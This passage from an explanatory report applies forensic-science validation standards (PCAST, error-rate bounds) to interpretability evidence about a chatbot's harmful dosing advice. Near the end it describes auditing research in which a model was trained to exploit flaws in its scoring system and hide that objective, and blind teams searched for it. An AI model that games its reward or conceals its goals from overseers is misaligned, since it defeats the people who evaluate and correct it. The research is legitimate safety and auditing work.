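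The reply is right about recommendations that depend on a particular mechanism. If a board tells the vendor to delete a batch of documents and retrain, but the hospital's instructions caused the failure, other patients remain in danger. Routing dosing questions to a pharmacist would work under either explanation, so the board can recommend it on modest evidence. The board needs much better evidence before it recommends deleting the documents as the solution. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), an Australian coroner made a related point about a 2005 air crash in Queensland. The coroner largely commended the ATSB's framework but said that issues of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof.

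A board should be more cautious in stating the probable cause than in making recommendations, because readers will treat the probable cause as an explanation of the accident. A board that has only a probe result can recommend further tests and a safeguard, but it should leave the feature out of the probable cause until someone has altered the feature and seen the advice change.

| | Accident board | US civil court |
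|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent another accident | Decide whether a defendant must compensate a claimant |
| Standard | None in the NTSB's rules; 66% or more for each link at the ATSB | More likely than not for each element |
| Tolerance of uncertainty | High: it can name several causes, report unproven risks or investigate further | Low: it must decide for one side on the evidence presented |
| Cost of error | A useless fix, or a hazard that remains across an industry | A blameless defendant pays, or an injured person gets nothing |
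| Use of internal evidence | A lead for further tests; strong support needed if the fix depends on the mechanism | Often unnecessary; important when liability depends on which part of the system failed |

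## What the 2009 and 2016 forensic science reviews require of a method

An accident board can act on a weaker finding than a court, but neither can tell how weak a finding is until someone has measured the method's error rate. For decades, forensic examiners compared fingerprints, bullets and hairs for American juries without measured error rates. The National Research Council in 2009 and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in 2016 reviewed these methods and described what was missing. Much of what they asked for also applies to an analyst who interprets features inside a language model.

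### The 2009 report

By 2016, DNA testing had led courts to exonerate 342 people, many of them convicted partly on testimony from examiners who said that hairs, bullets or bite marks implicated them. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, though fingerprint examiners had long called their method infallible. Congress called for a review, and the National Research Council of the National Academies published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in 2009.

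According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), the council's main conclusion was that no method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to one person or object consistently and with high certainty. Examiners relied largely on their own experience and judgement. Few studies had compared their answers with the truth, so most fields had no measured error rate. Nobody had counted how common the features were. A nick that appears in both a shoe and a shoeprint proves little if many shoes have a similar one. Examiners often knew details of the case that could sway them. An examiner who declared a false match might never find out, because investigators rarely learn the true source of a sample for certain.

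Examiners also overstated their results, and some testified that they were 100% certain or that their error rate was zero. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) reports that FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 comparisons in which examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable under a microscope, and that in nine of them the hairs came from different people. It also cites a later review of old cases, which found that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the trials in which prosecutors used their hair evidence against the defendant.

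The council was also troubled that police departments and prosecutors controlled many of the laboratories, and it urged Congress to pay for making the laboratories independent. A vendor's interpretability team has a similar conflict of interest when it investigates the vendor's chatbot.

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences supported the recommendations, but one prosecutor told a Senate committee that the report was an "agenda-driven attack". Jeff Sessions, then a senator, complained that it cast doubt on principles that investigators had used for decades. The Justice Department and the federal standards agency, NIST, responded to the report by setting up a national commission on forensic science. Sessions, by then attorney general, let the commission's charter expire in 2017.

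### Two kinds of validity

In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST whether scientists could do more to strengthen forensic science. Its working group, led by the geneticist Eric Lander, collected more than 2,000 papers. The group considered only methods in which an examiner compares the features of two samples, such as a crime-scene print and a suspect's print, to decide whether they share a source.

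PCAST divided validity into two parts. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner used it reliably in the case at hand. These parts correspond to the last two requirements of Rule 702, that the methods be reliable and that they be reliably applied. A good examiner using a valid method can still fail the second part, for instance by drawing a conclusion from a fingerprint more smudged than any in the studies.

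Researchers establish foundational validity differently for objective and subjective methods. An objective method has steps defined precisely enough that a machine, or a person using little judgement, can carry them out. Scientists can test each step separately, as they have for the analysis of DNA from a single person.

A subjective method has no such steps to test. Two firearms examiners may notice different scratches on a cartridge case, weigh the same scratch differently and demand different degrees of similarity. Their profession's standard is "sufficient agreement", which it defines as agreement so close that it is practically impossible for another tool to have made the mark. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* notes that critics have repeatedly called this definition circular. PCAST concluded that researchers have to treat the examiner as a black box, by giving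 many examiners many problems with known answers and counting the mistakes.

Experience can't replace such a study, because examiners don't learn from casework when they are wrong. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, reasoning that the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. He had assumed that every mistake comes to light. Certification and professional societies can't replace a study either, since pseudosciences have them too.

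PCAST set these conditions for a validation study:

- It uses many examiners and many samples, as varied and as difficult as those in real cases.
- Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with knows the answers.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance.
- People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee it.
- Other scientists can inspect the data, software and results.
- Separate groups have reached similar conclusions.

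Small design choices can invalidate a study. In some firearms studies, every questioned bullet came from one of the guns provided, so examiners could find matches by elimination. These "closed-set" studies underestimated the false positive rate by a factor of more than 100.

| Method | PCAST's verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid | Scientists had measured the reliability of each step |
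| DNA from complex mixtures | Subjective interpretation not valid; some software valid within a narrow range | Tests supported the software for three contributors, if the smallest supplied at least 20% of the DNA |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but with a substantial false positive rate | Two black-box studies |
| Firearms | Not yet shown to be valid | One suitable study, with a false positive rate of 1 in 66 and an upper bound of 1 in 46 |
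| Bitemarks | Far from valid, with poor prospects | False positive rates typically above 10%; examiners could not agree on whether an injury was a human bite |

The history of DNA analysis should encourage anyone developing a new method. A New York court excluded DNA evidence in 1989 because laboratories had no validated procedure for declaring a match. Scientists then developed one, and DNA analysis became the standard for judging other forensic methods.

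### How an upper bound works

The FBI published its fingerprint study in 2011. It gave each of 169 examiners 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. To make the test realistic, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for lookalikes and used these as the non-matching pairs. Examiners reached a firm conclusion about a non-matching pair 3,628 times, and in six of these they wrongly declared a match:

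6 / 3,628 ≈ 0.17%, or about 1 in 600

That is the best single estimate, but the examiners may have been lucky. The upper 95% confidence bound is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For *k* errors in *n* independent tests, it is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer is exactly 5%:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

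Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. With six errors in 3,628 tests, the solution is about 0.33%, or 1 in 306. At that rate, examiners would have made about 12 errors on average, and would have made six or fewer only one time in 20.

If a study finds no errors, the equation becomes (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so that

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

where the approximation is good for large *n*. A perfect score in ten tests is therefore compatible with an error rate of 26%, and a perfect score in 100 tests with a rate of 3%. An analyst who wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests without a mistake. The FBI's follow-up study shows how misleading a zero can be. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners looked at some of the pairs again and made no false matches in 476 firm conclusions about non-matching pairs. The upper bound was 1 in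 160, which is worse than the bound from the study with six errors, because the follow-up was so much smaller.

The second black-box study came from the Miami-Dade police laboratory. Examiners made 42 false matches in 995 firm conclusions, a rate of 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The non-matching pairs should have been easier than those in the FBI study, because the researchers did not search a database for similar prints. The researchers thought 35 of the 42 errors were probably clerical, and excluding those would lower the upper bound to 1 in 73. PCAST refused to exclude them, because researchers who can discard errors after seeing the results can produce almost any error rate. It recommended telling jurors about both studies and the upper bound from each.

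These calculations assume that the tests are independent. The FBI's 3,628 decisions involved only 169 examiners and 224 non-matching pairs, so a few deceptive pairs could have affected many of the decisions, and the bound probably understates the uncertainty. This mistake is much easier to make with AI, because an analyst could run a tool 10,000 times on one model and report the runs as 10,000 independent tests.

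### Objections to PCAST

The Justice Department objected on the day the report came out, saying that PCAST had ignored numerous published studies that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria. PCAST (2017) responded in an addendum that it had asked for the missing studies and considered more than 400 papers cited by 26 respondents. It had already reviewed most of those papers. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

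The National District Attorneys Association argued that some forensic methods are skills learned through experience, not sciences, and so need no validation studies. This argument is weak under *Kumho Tire*, which requires experts who rely on experience to show that their methods are reliable too. None of the organisations that thought subjective methods could go untested explained how else to find out whether such a method gives right answers.

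Fingerprint specialists on a federal standards committee compared themselves to doctors, who often rely on judgement to treat patients when evidence is lacking. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence governs what they do. The committee made a stronger objection that if only black-box studies count, researchers will spend their limited money on scoring examiners and neglect the work of finding out what examiners do and turning it into an objective method. PCAST accepted this objection for fingerprints, where the basic studies existed. It told untested fields that they could skip the black-box studies if they stopped testifying from the subjective method and developed an objective one.

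Agar (2022) complained in the *Baylor Law Review* that PCAST's report was never peer reviewed and that it wrongly dismissed casework and experience as a basis for testimony. Rule 702 gives the second complaint some support, because it allows experience to qualify a witness as an expert. But the judge must also be satisfied that the method works, which the witness's qualifications don't establish.

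The Justice Department returned to the subject in January 2021, arguing in a statement that black-box studies are not always necessary and that PCAST's criteria were too narrow. Carter (2021), in *DOJ's Forensic Science Guidance is Putting the Innocent At-Risk*, pointed out that the statement was unsigned. By then the FBI had already conceded much of the argument in practice by barring its examiners from claiming a zero error rate and from citing the number of examinations they had done as a sign of accuracy.

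### Volunteers and inconclusive answers

People who accept the need for black-box studies still disagree about how to interpret the results. Examiners usually volunteer, and PCAST warned that better examiners are more likely to do so. They also know they are being tested, which changes how people work. Some leave questions unanswered, and *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* examines the bias this can cause. Suppose examiners answer 700 of 1,000 questions and get four wrong, an error rate of about 0.6%. If they skipped the other 300 because those were hard, and would have got 5% of them wrong, the true rate across all 1,000 is 1.9%.

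The treatment of "inconclusive" answers can matter even more. PCAST left them out when it calculated false positive rates, because prosecutors rarely use an inconclusive result against anyone. It gave the extreme example of a method that returns 990 inconclusive answers and ten false matches in 1,000 tests. Dividing by all the tests gives an error rate of 1%, although every firm answer was wrong. In the Miami-Dade study, examiners gave 403 inconclusive answers about non-matching pairs, and the error rate depends heavily on how one counts them:

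- 4.2% if they are left out (42 of 995)
- 3.0% if they count as correct (42 of 1,398)
- 31.8% if they count as errors (445 of 1,398)

An examiner who calls a mark too faint to judge may well be right, so the last figure is too harsh. But if "inconclusive" can never be wrong, an examiner can avoid every difficult question in a study and then give firm answers to equally difficult ones in court. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* describes a compromise in which a panel of experts decides which samples should be judged inconclusive. When 13 firearms examiners tried this on 20 sets, they were unanimous only about the seven true matches. Researchers testing an interpretability tool will also have to decide how to score cases where the tool finds no clear cause, and they should publish all the counts so that others can recalculate the error rate.

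A validation study can also contain statistical errors. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024) argued in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence* that a 2023 study of cartridge cases did.

### How courts have responded

The reviews have had their clearest effect on firearms evidence. Garrett (2023) reported that more than half the rulings in a database of firearms evidence rulings dated from after 2010, and listed the two reviews among the causes. In a 2019 murder case in Washington, D.C., described in *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), an examiner was ready to testify that the defendant's pistol had fired a cartridge casing. Judge Edelman found too little evidence that examiners can reliably make such a match, and let the examiner say only that the pistol could not be excluded as the source.

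Maryland's highest court reached a similar result in 2023, by four votes to three. According to The Gazette (2026), the majority accepted that examiners can tell whether marks are consistent with a particular gun, but not that they can reliably link an unknown bullet to it. *Maryland Supreme Court Resists "Unqualified" Firearms-toolmark Testimony* (2023) described the court as the first state supreme court to hold unequivocally that an examiner may not identify a particular gun as the source without some qualification, and noted that the court did not specify the qualification. *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the ruling did not entitle a man convicted of murder on similar testimony to a new trial, because his lawyer had known that the issue was in dispute.

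In *State v. Adams* (2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals went further and reversed convictions because the state had not shown that the examiners' method was scientifically valid. The court objected that the method was subjective and that each practitioner had a different error rate. The Oregon Supreme Court has agreed to review the decision.

Colorado's court of appeals, by contrast, upheld a decision to admit firearms evidence without a hearing, according to the Colorado Bar Association's summary, *People v. Rodriguez-Ortiz*. The court knew of the criticisms but ruled this way because many courts had found the method reliable and this expert had admitted its shortcomings. The Colorado Supreme Court (2026) agreed in February to decide whether such evidence is admissible. Canadian judges have admitted firearms comparison for nearly 100 years and still do so routinely, according to an abstract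 by the legal scholar Sara Gordon in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

Courts have a century of precedent for admitting firearms evidence, and judges are reluctant to overturn it, so a judge may admit a firearms method that has been poorly tested. Interpretability methods have no such precedent, so a judge would need a different reason to admit evidence from a sparse autoencoder.

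### From group data to one case

Faigman, Scurich and Albright proposed a broader test in *Scientific Guidelines for Evaluating the Validity of Forensic Feature-Comparison Methods* (2023). They wanted courts to use the ordinary standards of applied science. Applied scientists typically start with a discovery about a natural process, develop a theory of how it works, build an instrument based on that theory, and test their predictions of what the instrument will do. The four guidelines cover whether the method is plausible, whether the research behind it is well designed, whether other scientists can replicate the results, and whether there is a valid way to reason from group data to an individual case.

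The first guideline goes beyond PCAST's criteria, under which a method could pass on accuracy alone even if nobody understood why it worked. But meeting it should carry little weight for interpretability evidence, because almost anyone can think of a plausible story about how a feature with a suggestive label produced the chatbot's answer.

The fourth guideline is harder to meet. A false positive rate of 1 in 600 is an average over many examiners and prints. The rate for one examiner and one smudged print could be far higher, and the study does not show how much higher. The patient's analyst faces the same difficulty when applying an error rate from small research models to the hospital's chatbot, because the analyst has to know which differences between the models affect accuracy.

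### Where the analogy holds

The patient's analyst shares several weaknesses with a firearms examiner. Both use their own judgement to decide which features count, may know which answer one side wants, and cannot look up the correct answer afterwards.

The police are more likely to find a similar fingerprint from an innocent person when they search a database of millions than when they check one suspect, and PCAST said that examiners should correct for the size of the search. Analysts who search a model for the cause of a failure face the same problem. Suppose a sparse autoencoder yields 1,000 candidate features, one of which caused the bad advice. A test that detects the true cause 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about ten features that did not cause it. Any one flagged feature then has only about an 8% chance of being the cause.

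### Where it breaks down

Much of model analysis is automated, and some of the automated steps, such as recording activations and patching a value, are objective in PCAST's sense. Researchers can check these steps one at a time. Labelling is not objective even when a language model does it, because nobody can state the rule by which the model chose its words. Researchers would have to test that step as a black box, much as they test a human examiner.

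A method based on precise mathematics still needs testing. In a murder case in upstate New York, STRmix and another program, TrueAllele, gave different results on whether the defendant had contributed about 1% of a sample. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because the mathematics made it impossible for the program to implicate the wrong person. PCAST replied that the calculation depended on assumptions about DNA profiles that could be wrong. Influence functions also depend on assumptions, in their case about how a model would respond to different training data.

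PCAST wrote for criminal courts, where a false positive can send an innocent person to prison, so it focused on false positives. It considered a false positive rate above 5% too high for any method that examiners use to identify a source in court. Civil courts treat false positives and false negatives as equally bad, so a tool's rate of missed causes matters just as much there. PCAST did not apply its standard to criminal investigations, since detectives may follow leads from exploratory methods. An accident board may likewise use such methods to choose its next experiment.

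The biggest practical advantage of model analysis is that analysts can copy the evidence. Nobody can exactly reproduce a smudged fingerprint, but if the vendor has kept the right version of the chatbot and its settings, both sides can examine identical copies and rerun the conversation. They can also design a test for the case by training different known causes of the failure into several copies and asking an analyst to identify the cause in each without being told. Such a test would resemble the case more closely than any fingerprint study could, although a planted cause may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Rerunning the same analysis on the same copy is less useful, because a tool can give the same wrong answer every time.

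False positives are also harder to define here than in fingerprint comparison. Two prints either came from the same finger or did not, but the chatbot's advice may have had several causes, some more important than others. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a false positive before they can measure how often one occurs. If an analyst blames a feature that accounts for a tenth of the effect, PCAST's criteria do not help decide whether that is a success or an error.

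However, an analyst can test a causal claim on the chatbot itself by suppressing the feature and asking the patient's question again, whereas a firearms examiner cannot replay a shooting with a different gun. This experiment may make a black-box study unnecessary for the narrow claim that suppressing the feature changes the advice. But the feature's label and its role in the original answer are still open to interpretation, and only tests with known answers can show how often such interpretations are wrong.

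## Can the explanation be tested and shown wrong?

Before anyone suppresses a feature in the hospital's chatbot, the patient's analyst should say what result would count against the explanation. The claim that the feature "make up for missed doses" caused the answer rules out almost nothing. If suppressing the feature changes the advice, the analyst can say that this supports the claim. If the advice stays the same, the analyst can say that another part of the network compensated. If the feature is just as strong when the chatbot gives good advice, the analyst can say that it acts only in certain contexts.

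Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, hold that a valid mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could fail. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, so that an analyst cannot easily adjust them to absorb contrary results. In the hospital case, a claim that meets these conditions might look like this:

| | Vague claim | Testable claim |
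|---|---|---|
| Component | A feature about missed doses | Feature 4,812 at layer 20 of the version that answered the patient |
| Behaviour | The answer | Telling patients who missed a dose of a blood thinner to double the next one |
| Intervention | None | Hold the feature at its average value for ordinary questions about medicines |
| Predicted change | None | Over 200 new questions, harmful answers fall from 60% to below 10%, and answers to other dosing questions stay the same |
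| Rival explanation | None | The feature only registers that the patient missed a dose, and other components decide what to advise |

Both explanations in the last row predict that suppressing the feature will stop the bad advice. The rival explanation predicts this because a chatbot that doesn't register a missed dose has no reason to recommend doubling the next one. Other experiments can distinguish the two. If the rival explanation is right, the feature will be just as strong when the chatbot correctly tells a patient to skip the missed dose, and strengthening it further should do little. If the analyst's explanation is right, strengthening the feature during a good answer should produce a bad one.

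### Would the method find the same thing in a random network?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the analysis compared many small regions without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that analysts of AI models face a similar problem. The paper recommends a null baseline, which means running the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism, usually one with random weights, and checking whether the analysis still produces an explanation. The paper collects cases in which it did.

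| Method | What researchers obtained from random networks |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input mattered | Heatmaps that still looked plausible |
| Probes | High accuracy at reading concepts |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features that seemed interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | Many incompatible explanations of small networks |
| Causal abstraction, which matches a network to an algorithm | Close or perfect matches |

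The result for sparse autoencoders matters most to the patient's analyst. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model wrote labels for a sample of the autoencoders' features, and the researchers scored each label by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In the larger models, labels for the randomised copies often scored about as well as labels for the trained models.

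Features from the random copies, however, tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, and they did not become more complex in later layers as the real models' features did. A good labelling score is therefore weak support for the label "make up for missed doses". The analyst can test the label better with a message that shares no words with it, such as a patient writing "I forgot my tablet last night". If the label is right, the feature should respond to that message too.

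In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). They also did as well on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing features produces targeted changes in the model. Even a successful suppression experiment therefore needs a control, such as suppressing a random direction of the same size.

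The same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own, so they knew what an autoencoder should find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common. Missed doses of blood thinners are a rare topic in most text, so an autoencoder could easily lack a clean feature for them.

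*The Dead Salmons* proposes a statistical test as a remedy. The analyst applies the same method to *B* randomised networks and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely match the real one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied the test using 100 randomised copies of BERT, an older language model. Probes at every layer of the real model predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes at the middle layers did. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it. A probe that detects missed doses in the hospital's chatbot may likewise be picking up little more than the word "missed".

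Beating a random network is still a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that attribution methods can pass randomisation checks and still be uninformative for the task. Harder baselines include randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained copy. In the hospital case, a better baseline is the version from before the update, which gave good advice. If the analyst's method also identifies a "cause" of double-dosing advice in that version, its finding about the updated version means very little.

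More broadly, the paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Analysts would state which questions about the model the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would then report their uncertainty and every explanation that fits equally well. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

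### Necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching can test whether the feature was necessary or sufficient for the harmful advice, depending on which way the analyst copies its value. To test necessity, the analyst replaces the feature's value in the harmful run with its value from a similar question that the chatbot answers safely. If the harmful advice disappears, the original value was necessary. To test sufficiency, the analyst copies the value from the harmful run into the safe one and sees whether harmful advice appears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that neither result implies the other.

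Suppose the chatbot recommends doubling the dose only when one component detects the missed dose and another supplies a rule about catching up. Disabling either component stops the bad advice, but copying only one into a safe run doesn't produce it. Now suppose instead that two components each supply the rule and either is enough. Copying either into a safe run produces the bad advice, but disabling only one doesn't stop it because the other remains, as in the example of the two merging fires.

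Real models sometimes have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when an analyst disables the usual one, and cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. So the patient's analyst could reasonably suspect a backup if suppressing a component doesn't have the predicted effect. The analyst should then test that suspicion by naming the backup, predicting what will happen when both components are suppressed, and suppressing them. Otherwise, the analyst could excuse any failed test by saying that something else compensated.

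Sufficiency tests can also mislead. A component late in the network receives the results of earlier computation, so copying its value may transfer the harmful answer even if the component only passes that answer on.

Analysts usually measure the effect with the raw scores, called logits, that the model gives to possible next tokens. Let *D* be the logit for "double" minus the logit for "skip". When the analyst copies a value from the harmful run into the safe run,

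patching score = (*D*_patched − *D*_safe) / (*D*_harmful − *D*_safe)

A score of 0 means that the copied value had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it fully reproduced the harmful preference. If *D* is 3 in the harmful run, −2 in the safe run and 1 in the patched run, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The patched model prefers "double" because *D* is above zero. A score of 0.3 would have left *D* at −0.5 and the advice unchanged, so the analyst should report whether the advice changed as well as the score. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the component is 60% responsible, because two redundant components can each score 1.

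### What can distort the score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the result of activation patching can depend heavily on how researchers create the comparison run. Some add random noise to the numbers that represent key words, while others replace a key phrase with a similar one, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". In a test of factual recall, the peak effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement.

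Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states unlike any it met in training. In a task where the model had to choose between two names, some components normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise added, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Setting an internal value to zero carries a similar risk, and *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for such experiments, advises caution in interpreting the results.

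The patient's analyst should therefore compare her question with another that a patient might really ask. The choice of question still limits what the test can detect. Changing the drug reveals components that respond to the drug, and changing whether she missed a dose reveals components that respond to the missed dose. Neither change would reveal a component that makes the chatbot give dosing advice when it should refer the patient to a pharmacist, if that component behaves the same way in both runs.

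The choice of metric can hide a cause too. Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so they are poor at revealing components that push against an answer. In Zhang and Nanda's names task, the altered prompt left the original answer with an average probability of only 0.03, which had little room to fall, and the probability metric missed a component that the logit difference detected. In the hospital's chatbot, an analyst using probabilities might miss a component that guards against double doses.

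Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching metrics can change which components rank as most important. An analyst who chooses the metric after seeing the results can therefore choose which component to blame. Even a metric chosen in advance may miss the harm if it covers only one token, because equally dangerous advice can be worded differently, as in "double the dose" and "take two tablets tomorrow". The analyst should also generate full answers from the original and altered models and ask a pharmacist to classify them without being told which model produced each one.

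### New questions and changed prompts

Patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts that the analyst tried. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which look for a hypothesis, from confirmatory ones, which check it. An analyst who searched thousands of features using the patient's question has done only the exploratory part. To confirm the finding, the analyst should write down the claim and then test it on questions not used in the search, with different wordings and different blood thinners. To confirm a circuit, the analyst should replace the activations everywhere outside it, over a wide range of prompts, and check that the behaviour persists.

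Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random samples or the full dataset and reporting the failures, which makes it harder to pick only favorable examples. This matters in litigation because the side paying for the analysis wants favorable results.

A stricter test is to use the explanation to predict the chatbot's answers to changed prompts before running them. If the feature encodes a general rule about catching up on missed doses, the chatbot should also tell patients to double a missed antibiotic, whereas a fault confined to blood thinners should leave its antibiotic advice sound. These predictions conflict, so the test will refute at least one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give particular weight to success on data that was unavailable when someone devised the explanation. They also value precision. "Harmful answers will fall below 10%" is more precise than "harmful answers will become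 less common", so more results would refute it.

### When two explanations fit

Two different explanations may reproduce a model's behaviour equally well, even perfectly, which researchers call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons* gives a small example. A network receives a 0 or a 1, and two components, A and B, each copy it. The network outputs 1 if either component is 1, so the output always equals the input. If an analyst removes either component, the remaining circuit still gives every answer correctly. The two possible circuits are equally simple, so an analyst cannot choose between them on simplicity.

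Another experiment can separate the rival explanations. The analyst feeds the network a 0 and forces A to 1. The network outputs 1, but if only B mattered, it would have output 0. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the view that only A matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both components. In a large model, though, an analyst may not know which intervention would do this.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations for how a tiny trained network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

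The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates, all consistent with its activations. The researchers also searched the network for two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Wider networks generally had more explanations, and training on more tasks reduced the number, up to a point.

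A fair objection is that a language model is nothing like this network. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but they want someone to show why it would. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Lan and colleagues describe a related dispute in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and a third found both partly correct.

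Whether rival circuits matter depends on how the explanation will be used. Méloux and colleagues note that an engineer may be content with any explanation that helps predict and control the model. A court can also tolerate some ambiguity, provided the rival circuits all implicate the same defendant. The analyst can't rule out every possible circuit, but should test the rivals that would implicate someone else or call for a different fix.

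### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Some analysts make the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They test it using a method called causal abstraction. They first map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both give the same output. This sounds like a demanding test because it relies on interventions.

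Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task will fit any network that performs the task if the map between them can be as complex as the analyst likes. Passing such a test then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. In their experiments, an algorithm could even fit networks that were unable to perform the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. With a complex map, the researchers reached 100% agreement between an algorithm for this task and language models with random weights, apparently because a sufficiently powerful map can learn the task itself.

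The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that an analyst could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' map failed when they tested it on names that were not in its training data. Simple linear maps also followed the model's real ability more closely as training progressed.

The proof undermines the claim of an analyst who trains a complex map and then says the chatbot "follows the catch-up rule". A judge could ask that analyst whether the map also fits a random network and whether it works on new questions. The proof does not undermine the patient's analyst, who suppresses one fixed direction in the activations and so makes a much more constrained claim. Insisting on linear maps would not solve everything, because there is evidence that models store some concepts in more complicated ways.

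### Better experiments than most forensic fields can run

Despite these problems, people who analyse models can run better experiments than most experts who testify about causes. *The Dead Salmons*, a paper largely about the field's failures, says that interpretability is well placed compared with other sciences because researchers have full access to the system, can intervene anywhere and can build their own null baselines. Joiner's experts could not expose people to PCBs and wait to see who developed cancer, so they relied on studies of mice and factory workers. The patient's analyst can change one value while keeping the question and the model's weights fixed, then repeat the experiment on a thousand questions. This avoids the unknown differences between groups that complicate any study of factory workers.

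This is an advantage, but an intervention can work by activating a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally. The experiment would then be sound but would not explain what happened to the patient. Analysts can reduce that risk by intervening with values the model itself produces on real questions.

### Testable and tested

Under *Daubert*, courts consider whether a technique can be and has been tested. Interpretability does well on the first point. Experiments could disprove the claim about feature 4,812 in several ways, and most of these experiments need few resources beyond access to the model. But they provide no evidence until someone runs them, and nobody can if the vendor has overwritten the version that answered the patient. Published tests of activation patching on other models cannot replace them, because Rule 702 also requires that the method be reliably applied to the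 case at hand.

A technique that has been tested may still have failed. If a lawyer cites the studies of automated labelling to show that scientists have tested the technique, the other side will probably use the results of those studies against it.

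## Measuring how often tools that read model internals are wrong

Measuring an error rate for the patient's analyst requires models whose faults are already known. Nobody has tested interpretability tools as rigorously as the FBI tested fingerprint examiners, but since 2025 researchers have run several tests on the same principle. They plant a fault in a model, or establish by experiment what caused one, and see whether an investigator who doesn't know the answer can find the fault or its cause. Most of these tests measure how often the investigator finds a real fault, but few measure how often the investigator reports one that doesn't exist, which is the error a defendant would care about most.

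### Two blind games

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

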